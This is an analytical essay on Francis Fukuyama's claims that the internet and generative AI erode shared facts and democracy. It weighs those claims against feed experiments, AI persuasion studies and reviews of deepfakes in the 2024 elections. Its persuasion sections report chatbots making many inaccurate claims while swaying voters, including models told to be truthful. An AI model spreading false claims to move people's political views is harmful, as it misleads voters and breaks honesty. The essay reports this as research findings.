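# Francis Fukuyama on Generative AI, Disinformation and Democratic Elections

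## Why does Fukuyama think citizens no longer share the same facts?

Francis Fukuyama is an American political scientist at Stanford University. He is best known for arguing that liberal democracy no longer had a serious ideological rival, in his 1989 essay "The End of History?", which he expanded into a book in 1992. Since 2016 he has often written that democracies are weakened because their citizens disagree about facts, such as who won an election or whether vaccines are safe, and have no institution that both sides trust to settle the matter. He mainly blames the internet and expects artificial intelligence to make the problem worse.

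Fukuyama's worry about AI concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It can make deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos of things that did not happen. Deepfakes lend themselves to disinformation, false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive (misinformation is false content whatever the intent). In *The Long Game* (2023), an interview with John Jamesen Gould for The Signal and the Human Rights Foundation, Fukuyama said he suspected that deepfakes would make everything digital untrustworthy within a couple of years. His explanation of why people disagree about facts predates that forecast and hardly involves AI.

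### How the internet became the chief cause

Few people can verify most of what they believe about crime or unemployment. In *The Emergence of a Post-Fact World*, an essay for Project Syndicate from the turn of 2017, Fukuyama argued that people believe such things because they trust impartial institutions whose job is to produce facts. Americans get crime figures from the Department of Justice and unemployment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He thought the New York Times was biased against Donald Trump, but it had systems to keep gross errors out of its pages. These institutions have epistemic authority, which means that people accept their word on matters of fact. Some of them, such as newspapers, broadcasters, publishers, scientific journals and courts, are intermediaries, which check claims before they reach the public.

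Fukuyama wrote that information online arrives from all sources "with equal credibility", and he saw no reason to think the good would drive out the bad. In this essay he also blamed Russia, which had flooded social media with trolls and bots, and Trump, who had suggested that the Federal Reserve was working for his opponent and that the election would be rigged. He added that Congress had in fact decayed under unlimited campaign finance, so "ordinary people are right to be upset". In *Francis Fukuyama: Democracy Needs Elites*, an early 2017 interview with Alexander Görlach, he called distrust of institutions "one result of the internet" and wondered whether democracies work well without some control by elites.

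For several years, Fukuyama gave more weight to other causes. He told Michał Matlak that the main threat to liberalism was the reaction against neoliberalism, the free-market policies of recent decades (*In conversation with Francis Fukuyama*, 2022). According to Commonweal's review of his work on liberalism, he blamed postmodern thinkers such as Michel Foucault, who treated claims to truth as reflections of power, and thought social media made the damage worse. By his June 2023 interview with Gould, he was calling the role of media technology "central", though he still attributed polarisation partly to economics and cultural alienation.

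In the same interview he drew on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*. Haidt thinks people mostly begin with the conclusion they want and accept the information that supports it, a habit known as motivated reasoning. In the traditional picture, a rational citizen takes in information and interprets it before forming a view of how the world ought to be. Fukuyama saw the desire to reach a preferred conclusion as the basic force, which partisan media play to and social media amplify by letting people tailor what they see. If he is right, restoring trustworthy sources would solve only part of the problem, because people can ignore them.

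In *It's the Internet, Dummy!*, written no earlier than June 2024, Fukuyama says a book convinced him that the internet and social media were "vastly more important drivers of polarization" than he had believed. The book was *Invisible Rulers* (2024) by Renée DiResta, a former colleague who had studied online disinformation at the Stanford Internet Observatory. He thought he had missed this because people his age still watched television and read newspapers. He cites a Pew survey in which the share of TikTok users who got news there rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023. Sean Hannity's programme on Fox News had around 2.1 million regular viewers, while the podcaster Joe Rogan had almost 17 million subscribers on YouTube.

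These figures show that audiences have moved online. They are weaker evidence of influence, because not every YouTube subscriber watches regularly, and some of the online stars Fukuyama lists, such as Charli d'Amelio, became famous for dancing.

### The argument of 2025

In *It's the Internet, Stupid*, published on 2 October, Fukuyama (2025) goes further and ranks the internet above every other cause of populism. He lists nine possible causes and grants that all of them played some role. He then asks which one can explain why populism rose in so many countries in the 2010s, when, in his view, social and economic conditions were about as good as they had ever been. He objects to the other eight as follows.

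| Candidate cause | Why he ranks it below the internet |
|---|---|
| Economic inequality from globalisation and neoliberal policy | About half of American voters chose Trump when jobs and growth were fairly strong; unemployment was far worse in 1933 and inflation in the 1970s |
| Racism, nativism and religious bigotry | Many Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans voted for Trump in 2020 and 2024 |
| Sorting by education and residence, and resentment of elites | Sorting is more likely an effect of some deeper change |
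| The talents of demagogues such as Trump | One man's talent cannot explain why so many Republicans gave up long-held beliefs, for instance on free trade |
| Mainstream parties' failure to deliver growth, jobs, security and infrastructure | Left-leaning politicians governed badly decades ago too |
| Dislike of the progressive left's cultural agenda | Feminism and identity politics are decades old, and the earlier backlash was milder |
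| Poor leadership on the progressive left | He treats this together with the cultural agenda and gives the same answer |
| Human nature | It does not change, so it cannot explain a sudden turn |

Timing supports only some of Fukuyama's objections to the other explanations, though his summary suggests it plays a larger role. It counts against human nature, poor government and the cultural agenda, which all long predate 2016, and against economic hardship, which had been worse before. He rejects racism, sorting and Trump's talent as explanations mostly for other reasons. He argues that racism applies to only some of the voters, and that sorting and Trump's hold on his party themselves need explaining.

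Fukuyama's explanation begins with the loss of intermediaries. Scientific journals, news organisations with professional standards, courts and universities used to certify, imperfectly, what was true. Once anybody could publish, these institutions had less control over what reached the public, and likes and shares began to replace their checking. Platforms made money from attention, so they rewarded sensational material. Their recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, usually to hold that user's attention, led people to sources that few would have taken seriously before. Individuals could also reach far more people. A big newspaper had perhaps a million readers in one region, whereas Fukuyama says individual influencers have hundreds of millions of followers around the world.

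Fukuyama adds that the collapse of the filters was both a cause and an effect of the wider loss of trust in institutions. If it was partly an effect, some of the distrust must have come from elsewhere, which is a larger concession than he acknowledges.

Fukuyama also thinks the internet explains the odd form that populism now takes. Earlier right-wing movements had an economic or political ideology, but he describes today's populists as sharing a belief that the visible evidence is fake and that hidden elites are manipulating it. His main example is opposition to vaccines, which he cannot trace to any conservative principle, yet it put Robert F. Kennedy Jr. in charge of American health policy. In his account, people who wanted to believe that evil forces were at work found plenty of confirmation online, and no number of scientific studies could change their minds.

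Fukuyama illustrates the mechanism with an example about yoga that he takes from DiResta. A woman follows yoga accounts because she cares about her health. A prominent yoga teacher with many such followers begins to promote QAnon, the conspiracy theory that ties leading Democrats to child sacrifice. The platform's algorithm detects that the audiences for yoga and QAnon overlap, without interpreting the content of either. It then recommends conspiratorial posts to other people who like yoga, including the woman, who never looked for them. Fukuyama's 2024 essay uses the same example with anti-vaccine theories in place of QAnon.

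This example is important because it is the only one in which he describes people coming to conspiracy theories without having wanted them. If motivated reasoning were the only cause, only people already inclined to believe the theories would accept them. But he gives no figures for how many yoga followers changed their minds, or how many already distrusted conventional medicine, as some people in wellness circles did long before platforms recommended anything. The story shows how an algorithm could spread such a belief, but it doesn't show that algorithms are the main reason people hold it.

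### Does the timing establish a cause?

Elimination can identify a cause when the list of possible causes is complete and each acts alone. Neither condition holds here, and Fukuyama says that all nine causes contributed. An old grievance may build slowly and take effect late. The financial crisis of 2008 and the arrival of more than a million asylum seekers in Europe in 2015 were also close in time to the rise of populism. He mentions financial crises and mass migration but dismisses them, arguing that those of the twentieth century were worse.

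Fukuyama's dates for the internet are rather loose. He puts its privatisation in the 1990s and the development of social media in the early 2000s, a decade or two before 2016. During part of that gap, the same technology seemed to help democracy. In the post-fact essay, he recalled how it had helped crowds to mobilise from Ukraine to Egypt. He told Joseph Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* that as late as the 1990s he had expected biotechnology to matter more. A defender could reply that smartphones and algorithmic feeds arrived later and fit the dates better. That may well be right, but it would be a narrower claim than one about the internet.

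Fukuyama doubts that racial resentment can be the general explanation for populism, because Poland is ethnically homogeneous and still elected a populist government. He does not apply the same test to his own explanation, the internet. Populists do well in some countries with near-universal internet access and poorly in others, and the 2025 essay does not explain why.

### The experiments of 2020

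Experiments can more directly test the part of the argument about algorithms. In 2024 Fukuyama conceded that many academic studies had found that social media deepened existing divisions without persuading anyone to switch sides. The largest set of experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw.

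Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, randomly assigned some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and the change lasted three months. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They also saw more political material and more from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what one would expect from Fukuyama's account of algorithms. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably.

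In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions* (2023), the same team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. As a result, people saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but they did not become less polarised. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed users about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and found no measurable effect on how extreme their views were or whether they believed false claims.

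In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote and compared them with others who left for only one week. Staying away longer had no significant effect on polarisation, turnout or whether people thought the election legitimate. Leaving Facebook may have reduced both belief in false stories circulating online and knowledge of general news.

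Fukuyama answers such studies by saying that social media has "deepened, shaped, and pathologized" the way partisans think, even where it converts nobody. The results also fit poorly with that answer, since the researchers measured belief in false claims and in the election's legitimacy as well as partisanship. But the experiments lasted only a few weeks or months, after a decade of use, and a person who leaves Facebook still lives among friends, politicians and journalists who use it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) found that Meta had altered its algorithm around the election to reduce untrustworthy news, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have carried less of it than usual. The experiments also couldn't bring back the newspapers and broadcasters whose loss is central to his argument. They are strong evidence against the claim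 that algorithms polarise people individually, but they barely test whether a society without trusted intermediaries loses its common stock of facts.

### Did the internet create these beliefs or reveal them?

The philosopher Dan Williams replied to the 2025 essay within a week. His Public Seminar article, *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), quotes Fukuyama's remark that nobody wins attention online by being sober or judicious, and finds in it "a grain of truth" but also wishful thinking. Williams agrees that the gatekeepers have gone and that this has helped populists, but disagrees about what they kept out. He thinks editors and broadcasters excluded ideas that were already popular, some vile and others merely conservative, and that social media gave those ideas a platform. He cites research by Laurenz Guenther, which found that on cultural questions such as immigration the average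 European voter is as far from the average member of parliament as conservative members are from socialist ones. Williams writes that if everyone were like Fukuyama, social media would look radically different regardless of the algorithms.

On both Fukuyama's and Williams's accounts, populism would surge once the gatekeepers lost control, so the timing of the surge can't show which of them is right. Evidence on whether more people believe conspiracy theories than before would. Williams points to work by Joe Uscinski and others which suggests that such beliefs are no more common now than in the past. Fukuyama's figures from 2024 are striking (some 70% of Republicans rejected the 2020 result, and some 17% of Americans accepted a version of QAnon), but each describes a single moment, so neither shows a rise in conspiratorial belief in general.

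Williams therefore has the better evidence on how common these beliefs are, but his case is less complete on their consequences. The share of people who hold a belief can stay steady in surveys while those people find one another, raise money and win office, as the anti-vaccine movement seems to have roughly done. The difference matters for policy. In *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2023) wants to let users choose among independent services that filter what platforms show them. If Williams is right, many users would choose a filter that showed them what they already liked.

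Fukuyama's memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man*, published in September 2026, again emphasizes an older idea. According to Quillette's *Last Man Standing* (2026), he attributes the past decade's turmoil to an urge to struggle for its own sake, which peace and prosperity leave unsatisfied. He told Prospect of a "generational cycle" in which people who have never lived under a dictatorship stop valuing liberal democracy, and gave young Poles as his example. He also still points to the internet, repeating in a 2026 conversation with Yascha Mounk, *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, that it had eliminated the intermediaries who used to certify information. But elsewhere in the series he told Mounk that there were seven competing theories of liberalism's crisis, and he did not single out the internet as the main one.

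The two explanations can fit together, with boredom making people want to believe that something is badly wrong and the internet supplying the material. But they compete to explain why the change came in the 2010s. If boredom is a fixed human trait, it cannot explain the timing, which is the objection Fukuyama raised in 2025 to explanations based on human nature. A generation without memories of dictatorship can explain it, at least in Poland, without reference to technology.

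## Does he see generative AI as something new or as more of the same?

Fukuyama thinks Americans stopped agreeing on basic facts years before AI could generate convincing videos. He most directly addresses what AI adds in *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, a conversation with Mathilde Fasting of the Norwegian think tank Civita, published by the magazine American Purpose in August 2023. When an audience member asked whether AI would speed up democratic decline, Fukuyama named two challenges. People would lose their certainty that anything they see online is authentic, and manipulators would be able to target them more cleverly. He called only the targeting "an intensification of what already exists", which implies that he sees the loss of certainty as new.

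Elsewhere in the conversation he distinguished less sharply between generative AI and earlier technologies. He said AI might "exacerbate" a disagreement about reality that social media had already produced, and one of his examples was the generative fill tool in Photoshop, a program people had used to doctor pictures for decades. He also compared AI with printing, radio and television, each of which spread faster than societies learned to regulate it. He said printing led to 150 years of religious warfare before people reconciled themselves to it.

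### Recordings that anyone can dispute

The internet weakened the institutions that vouch for claims. Photographs and recordings seemed to depend less on those institutions, because a person who distrusted every newspaper could still believe a tape. Deepfakes undermine that trust, and Fukuyama expects distrust of digital evidence to spread to social institutions in general. His example is a trial in which one side produces a photograph and the other side calls it manipulated or fabricated.

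Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, even if nobody has made a fake in that case. This advantage is known as the liar's dividend, and Fukuyama describes the problem without using the name. It matters to his wider argument because courts are among the intermediaries that can still settle a disputed fact, and they need evidence to do it.

One can doubt how new this is. People have always been able to write false letters, and they still rely on letters, mostly by asking where they came from. Courts likewise often ask a witness to vouch for a photograph. On this view, deepfakes make recordings like written documents, about as reliable as whoever supplies them. That is a real change, but how much harm it does depends on whether people still trust anyone to vouch for a recording. Fukuyama's newer worry therefore rests heavily on his older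 one.

In June 2023 he made a much stronger forecast, telling Gould that within a couple of years deepfakes would be too widespread for people to trust anything digital. He added that people would interpret what they saw "more and more in terms of their polarized biases". This connects deepfakes with motivated reasoning, because evidence cannot correct people's biases if nobody trusts it. He expected social trust to fall even more sharply as a result, and thought things would have to get a lot worse before anyone paid attention to solutions.

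Two years later, in his June 2025 essay *Delegation and Destruction*, Fukuyama wrote that his Instagram feed was full of videos of things he was "sure never happened", such as catastrophic building collapses and celebrities from Donald Trump's MAGA movement explaining how wrong they had been. He added that it was nearly impossible to verify whether the videos were real.

The part of the forecast about quantity seems to have come true, at least for him, but he had little trouble deciding what to believe. Presumably he knew that a real catastrophe would have been in the news, and that those celebrities were unlikely to recant. The first reason depends on news organisations, which he could evidently still rely on. The second depends on his existing opinion of Trump's supporters, and is close to the habit he had warned about. If one of them did recant on video, the same reasoning would lead him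 to dismiss the video.

His feed is also poor evidence of how often fakes succeed, since he could list only the ones he recognised. It supports the claim that viewers often cannot tell whether a clip is authentic by looking at it and have to rely on other knowledge, but that claim is weaker than the one he made in 2023.

### Targeting that adapts

Advertisers on social media already choose who sees which message. Fukuyama expects AI to make this targeting adaptive. When people notice the targeting, it can automatically change its approach, which makes the manipulation hard to detect.

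He illustrated the point with Twitter, where he thought coverage of the war in Ukraine had become subtly more sympathetic to Russia after Elon Musk took over. The example doesn't fit very well. If his impression was right, Musk had changed what users saw in general, which requires neither generative AI nor messages tailored to each person.

Researchers have given better reasons for expecting AI to help. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that microtargeting, or tailoring messages to individuals, has always been limited by the work of profiling people and writing a different message for each, and by the lack of dialogue. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, could remove those limits. The paper notes an older dispute about whether groups respond differently enough to the same message to make tailoring worthwhile, but says microtargeting has worked in a variety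 of settings.

The 2025 experiments give limited support to Fukuyama's fear of targeting. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial political issues in the United States and found that messages a language model had tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports a far larger test. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Under average conditions, the models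 moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points.

The researchers tried three ways of personalising the argument. They added the participant's starting opinion and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age, gender and party, and trained a second model to pick replies that suited the person. These methods added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Other changes had much larger effects, as these results from Hackenburg and colleagues show.

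| Change | Average gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message written by it | 2.9 |
| Replies picked by a second model that predicts what will persuade (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
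| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual | 0.4 |

These figures don't entirely rule out an effect from adaptive targeting. Every model in the study, with or without personal details, could respond to what the participant had typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the participant's replies.

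Selecting replies comes closer to what Fukuyama described. At each turn the system produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most, given the conversation so far. This helped open-source models considerably but added only about 0.6 points to commercial ones. Some of the gain may have come from choosing arguments that would have worked better on anybody.

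### What the chatbots did instead

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. When told to provide facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion.

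This suggests that Fukuyama misidentified what is new about AI persuasion. He thought of it as a better version of targeted advertising, and in that respect it has turned out to be only slightly better. The newer development is a machine that can argue with any number of people at once and answer every objection with a fact. An advertisement can't reply, and a human canvasser can talk to only one household at a time. The studies by Argyle and colleagues are a reason for some caution, because interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in them either. But the British experiments were very large and found that conversation had an advantage in tests of two different models.

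The experiments also suggest that manipulation may depend less on the big platforms. Targeted advertising requires personal data, which the platforms hold. Hackenburg and colleagues used the reply-picking method on an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, and it needed no access to anyone's browsing history.

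Most of the models' claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a sample of ratings from an AI system with web search to those of professional fact-checkers, then used the system to check more than 466,000 claims. It rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

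The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. The word "disinformation" fits this awkwardly, because it implies that somebody means to deceive. A campaign could spread a good deal of false information by asking a chatbot to be convincing, without ever asking it to lie.

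A second set of experiments, published by Lin and colleagues in Nature in December 2025, concerned candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a brief conversation with an AI moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. Arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

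Both sets of results are hard to reconcile with how stubborn Fukuyama thinks people are. He told Fasting that one group of Americans believes the 2020 election was stolen and that "no amount of contrary information can sway their belief". Yet Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive system would move people who initially disagreed with it by 26.5 points, using little besides information. Perhaps people resist facts less than he thinks and seldom meet anyone patient enough to supply them. The comparison is limited, though, because the British participants were discussing policy, and belief in a stolen election is more closely tied to party loyalty. The persuasion also faded, with about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remaining a month later.

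### Would it work outside an experiment?

The participants in the British study were paid, and a survey had asked them to talk to a chatbot. They could have stopped after two exchanges but averaged seven, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a machine. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, as Nature Asia points out, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments could not test the unnoticed manipulation that worried Fukuyama.

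By 2026 that doubt about willing listeners was less reassuring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, without any campaign having to find them.

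Distrust may limit how persuasive chatbots can be. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and for the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

This matters for Fukuyama because his two challenges partly work against each other. If people come to distrust everything digital, they should be harder for a chatbot to manipulate, but they would also be harder to inform, and Fukuyama has mostly been concerned with the second problem. The researchers had told ChatGPT not to invent evidence or deceive anyone, so the people who resisted it because it seemed biased were resisting an honest attempt to correct them.

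### How much weight does he give disinformation?

Even in 2023, Fukuyama did not treat AI-made fakes as the most important thing about new technology. He told Fasting that biotechnology might still have larger consequences than information technology, because it could let some people control the behaviour of others. He also said it was hard to predict how effective AI technologies would be in undermining democracy. That April, he had also written about AI and jobs in American Purpose's *AI, Technology, and Equality* (2023).

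In *Delegation and Destruction*, he distinguished the harm deepfakes were already doing from a harm still to come. He expected deepfakes to "further undermine trust in institutions and exacerbate polarization".

The later danger is that people will hand over too much authority to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Fukuyama compares this with delegation in any organisation, which loses control over what its agents do as it gives them more freedom. He called AI's threat to humanity existential. In a reader comment at Persuasion, which published the essay, Jerry Kaplan called this "a wild exaggeration" and argued that the real danger comes from malicious people who use AI as a tool. That would put the emphasis back on harms such as deepfakes, although Kaplan also thought the technology could help detect and protect against attacks.

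In 2026 Fukuyama gave yet another answer. In Aarhus University's *Fukuyama* (2026), an interview for a conference where he was to discuss trust in society, he was asked about the challenges AI poses for democratic institutions and replied that "the greatest fear is one of inequality". He said a few people might become fabulously rich while others lost their livelihoods to machines, and the leading countries in AI might become much more powerful than the rest. He did not mention deepfakes or disinformation.

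This supports only a limited conclusion, because the interviewer had introduced the question by saying that AI would change the labour market, which invited an answer about jobs. Fukuyama was also tentative about inequality. He said that AI might instead complement the work people already do and leave many of them better off, and concluded, "We simply don't know." In 2023 he had been similarly cautious about digital technology in general, which had widened the gap between graduates and everyone else but had also helped bring many millions of women into paid work.

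## What did he make of the 2024 elections, and what did AI do in them?

The 2024 elections were an early test of Fukuyama's 2023 forecast about deepfakes, because more people could vote that year than in any previous year. In three essays and two interviews about these elections, he did not mention AI, deepfakes or disinformation.

### How he explained the results

In *The State of Global Democracy in 2024*, an essay for Persuasion from the turn of the year, Fukuyama called Donald Trump's return the most serious negative development of 2023. He thought the United States mattered more than any other country to democracy worldwide. Depending on who won the election, it might leave NATO and embolden Russia, or it might reject populism and recover its prestige. He found hope in Poland, where a liberal coalition had defeated the right-wing Law and Justice party in October 2023.

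He did see an ordinary problem with what voters knew. He thought people answering polls knew little about Trump as he was then and only vaguely remembered his presidency before the pandemic. He thought trials might tell them more, and a conviction might move enough swing voters to decide the election. He was relying on courts to change people's minds, though courts are among the intermediaries he thinks the internet has weakened.

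That January he talked to the political scientist Ian Bremmer for GZERO Media's *America vs itself*. Bremmer said in his introduction that Americans no longer agreed on basic facts, and that a quarter of them believed the FBI was behind the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Fukuyama instead said there was "no principal reason" for democracy's troubles, and pointed to the stability of Russia and China and the failure of many democracies to provide growth, security and honest government.

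He also warned against assuming that a small elite in Hungary or Turkey had "pulled the wool over everybody's eyes", because authoritarian government had some genuine popularity. His better example was El Salvador, where Nayib Bukele had jailed suspected gang members without trial and greatly reduced violence. His fears about America were about what Trump would do in office, such as turning the Justice Department against his enemies and filling the civil service with loyalists.

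By September he was more hopeful. In *The Year of Elections Has Been Good for Democracy* (Foreign Affairs, 4 September 2024), Fukuyama reviewed the results in more than a dozen countries. Populists had won in some and lost in others. Narendra Modi's party had lost its majority in India, and in France left and centre parties had withdrawn their weaker candidates to keep Marine Le Pen's National Rally out of power. El Salvador, Indonesia, Slovakia and Italy worried him more. He credited the successes to the "steady, often boring work" of persuasion, mobilisation and coalition-building, and saw little evidence that these methods had stopped working.

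He called the American vote the biggest test, partly because Trump promised to weaken checks on presidential power, doubted the value of alliances and would almost certainly end support for Ukraine. Fukuyama also considered the United States an outlier because no European or Asian democracy had recently produced a leader who blatantly refused to accept an election result or provoked violence to stay in office. If Trump returned to power anyway, populists elsewhere would take note. In 2023, Fukuyama had used the belief in a stolen election to show that Americans no longer shared the same facts. Here he treated Republican tolerance of the Capitol attack as a sign of weakening democratic norms.

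He repeated much of this to Walter Isaacson two weeks later, in PBS's *Authoritarianism v. Democracy* (2024). He attributed populism to inequality, identity politics, fading memories of dictatorship and governments that failed to deliver. He left out the internet, although he gave it great weight in another text of that election year, *It's the Internet, Dummy!*

In *What Trump unleashed means for America*, a Financial Times essay of 8 November, Fukuyama (2024) called Trump's victory a decisive rejection of liberalism as it had developed since the 1980s. He blamed neoliberalism, which had taken jobs from the working class, and "woke liberalism", which had replaced concern for workers with protections for narrower groups. He wrote that Americans had voted "with full knowledge of who Trump was". Trump won even though a New York jury had convicted him in May, which gave voters the kind of information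 Fukuyama was hoping for in January.

That judgement is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on disinformation, although people can know what a candidate is like and still believe false things about the country. In the same essay, Fukuyama noted that most Republicans thought Joe Biden had stolen the 2020 election, but he blamed Trump for this and did not mention technology. The threats he described to reliable information came from government. Trump wanted to punish critical media, perhaps by taking away their licences, and might corrupt the agency that reported bad economic news, as Cristina Fernández de Kirchner had done in Argentina.

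Fukuyama explained the 2024 elections without citing deepfakes as a cause. He was still worried about deepfakes, though, since he wrote about them again in June 2025.

### What researchers found

The evidence on AI gives him little reason to revise those explanations. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2023 and 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results. Meta reported that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found AI in about 6% of its examples. Pictures and quotations taken out of context were far more common.

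Simon and Altay give several reasons. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but people have limited attention. Those who want misinformation could already find plenty, and most other people get their news from a few sources they trust. Votes also depend heavily on party loyalty, social identity and material circumstances, which campaigns struggle to overcome. An analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom voters chose. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with very little effect.

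The argument about demand is close to Fukuyama's view of motivated reasoning. He finds it alarming, but Simon and Altay find it partly reassuring, because making fakes more realistic would add little. The argument from advertising is weaker, since chatbots in experiments have changed opinions much more than advertisements usually do. Simon and Altay reply that getting voters into such conversations is still costly.

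The percentages do not measure what voters saw, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and may not recognise AI-written text. Simon and Altay want much better data, but they argue that a large effect would have left traces, for instance in a gap between polls and results. They think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024, found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. These included parodies, chatbots that gave wrong answers to honest questions, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

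For each of the 39 deceptive cases, four of which were financial scams, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar with actors, video editors or Photoshop experts. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. They also describe effective fakes that needed no AI. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Modi would not win.

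WIRED's list probably missed many cases, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries over a longer period. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates are convincing for a single video but less so for ten thousand different ones, where a few hundred dollars each would be a serious obstacle. They answer that the bottleneck is reaching an audience, which AI does not make cheaper.

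Many of the countries in Fukuyama's Foreign Affairs essay also appear in this research. The AI findings below come from Simon and Altay's review, except those on Indonesia, which come from Kapoor and Narayanan.

| Election | Fukuyama's account | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2023 | Javier Milei benefited from disgust with the ruling Peronists | Both main candidates used it for memes and campaign images, most of them labelled or obviously artificial |
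| Slovakia, 2023 | Robert Fico returned to power and promised to end strong support for Ukraine | A fake audio clip suggesting that his pro-European rival was rigging the vote went viral two days before polling |
| Bangladesh | Sheikh Hasina held on amid protests, then fled in August | Deepfakes made up 1.9% of the content that fact-checkers examined |
| Indonesia | Prabowo Subianto may have won on his predecessor's popularity | Cartoon avatars made Prabowo, a former general, look likeable |
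| India | Modi's party lost its majority, with heavy losses in the north | About 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content |
| South Africa | Voters punished a corrupt ruling party without fully embracing populists | Voters saw little AI content, most of it crude |
| United Kingdom | Labour defeated the Conservatives after 14 years of stagnation | Researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes |

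Slovakia is the most serious case, and some have called it the first election that a deepfake decided. Simon and Altay side with researchers who doubt this. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which could explain both why the deepfake spread and why Fico won. This explanation fits Fukuyama's older argument well, because it makes the deepfake a symptom of lost trust. He discussed Fico's victory in Foreign Affairs without mentioning the deepfake.

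### The New Hampshire robocall

In the best-known American case, thousands of voters received an automated phone call in January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary. An AI clone of Biden's voice asked them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call.

The technology mattered less than the headlines suggested. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call was a recording that played the same words to everyone and couldn't respond to them. A human impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. To obey it, a voter also had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask people to stay at home.

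Nobody knows how many voters, if any, stayed away because of the call. It did not change the winner, since Biden won the primary easily on write-in votes even though he was not on the ballot. In Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier called incidents like this one "significant" but said they did not seem to have decided any election he knew of.

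The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million. It already had rules against such robocalls, and it enforces them whether or not the caller uses AI. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

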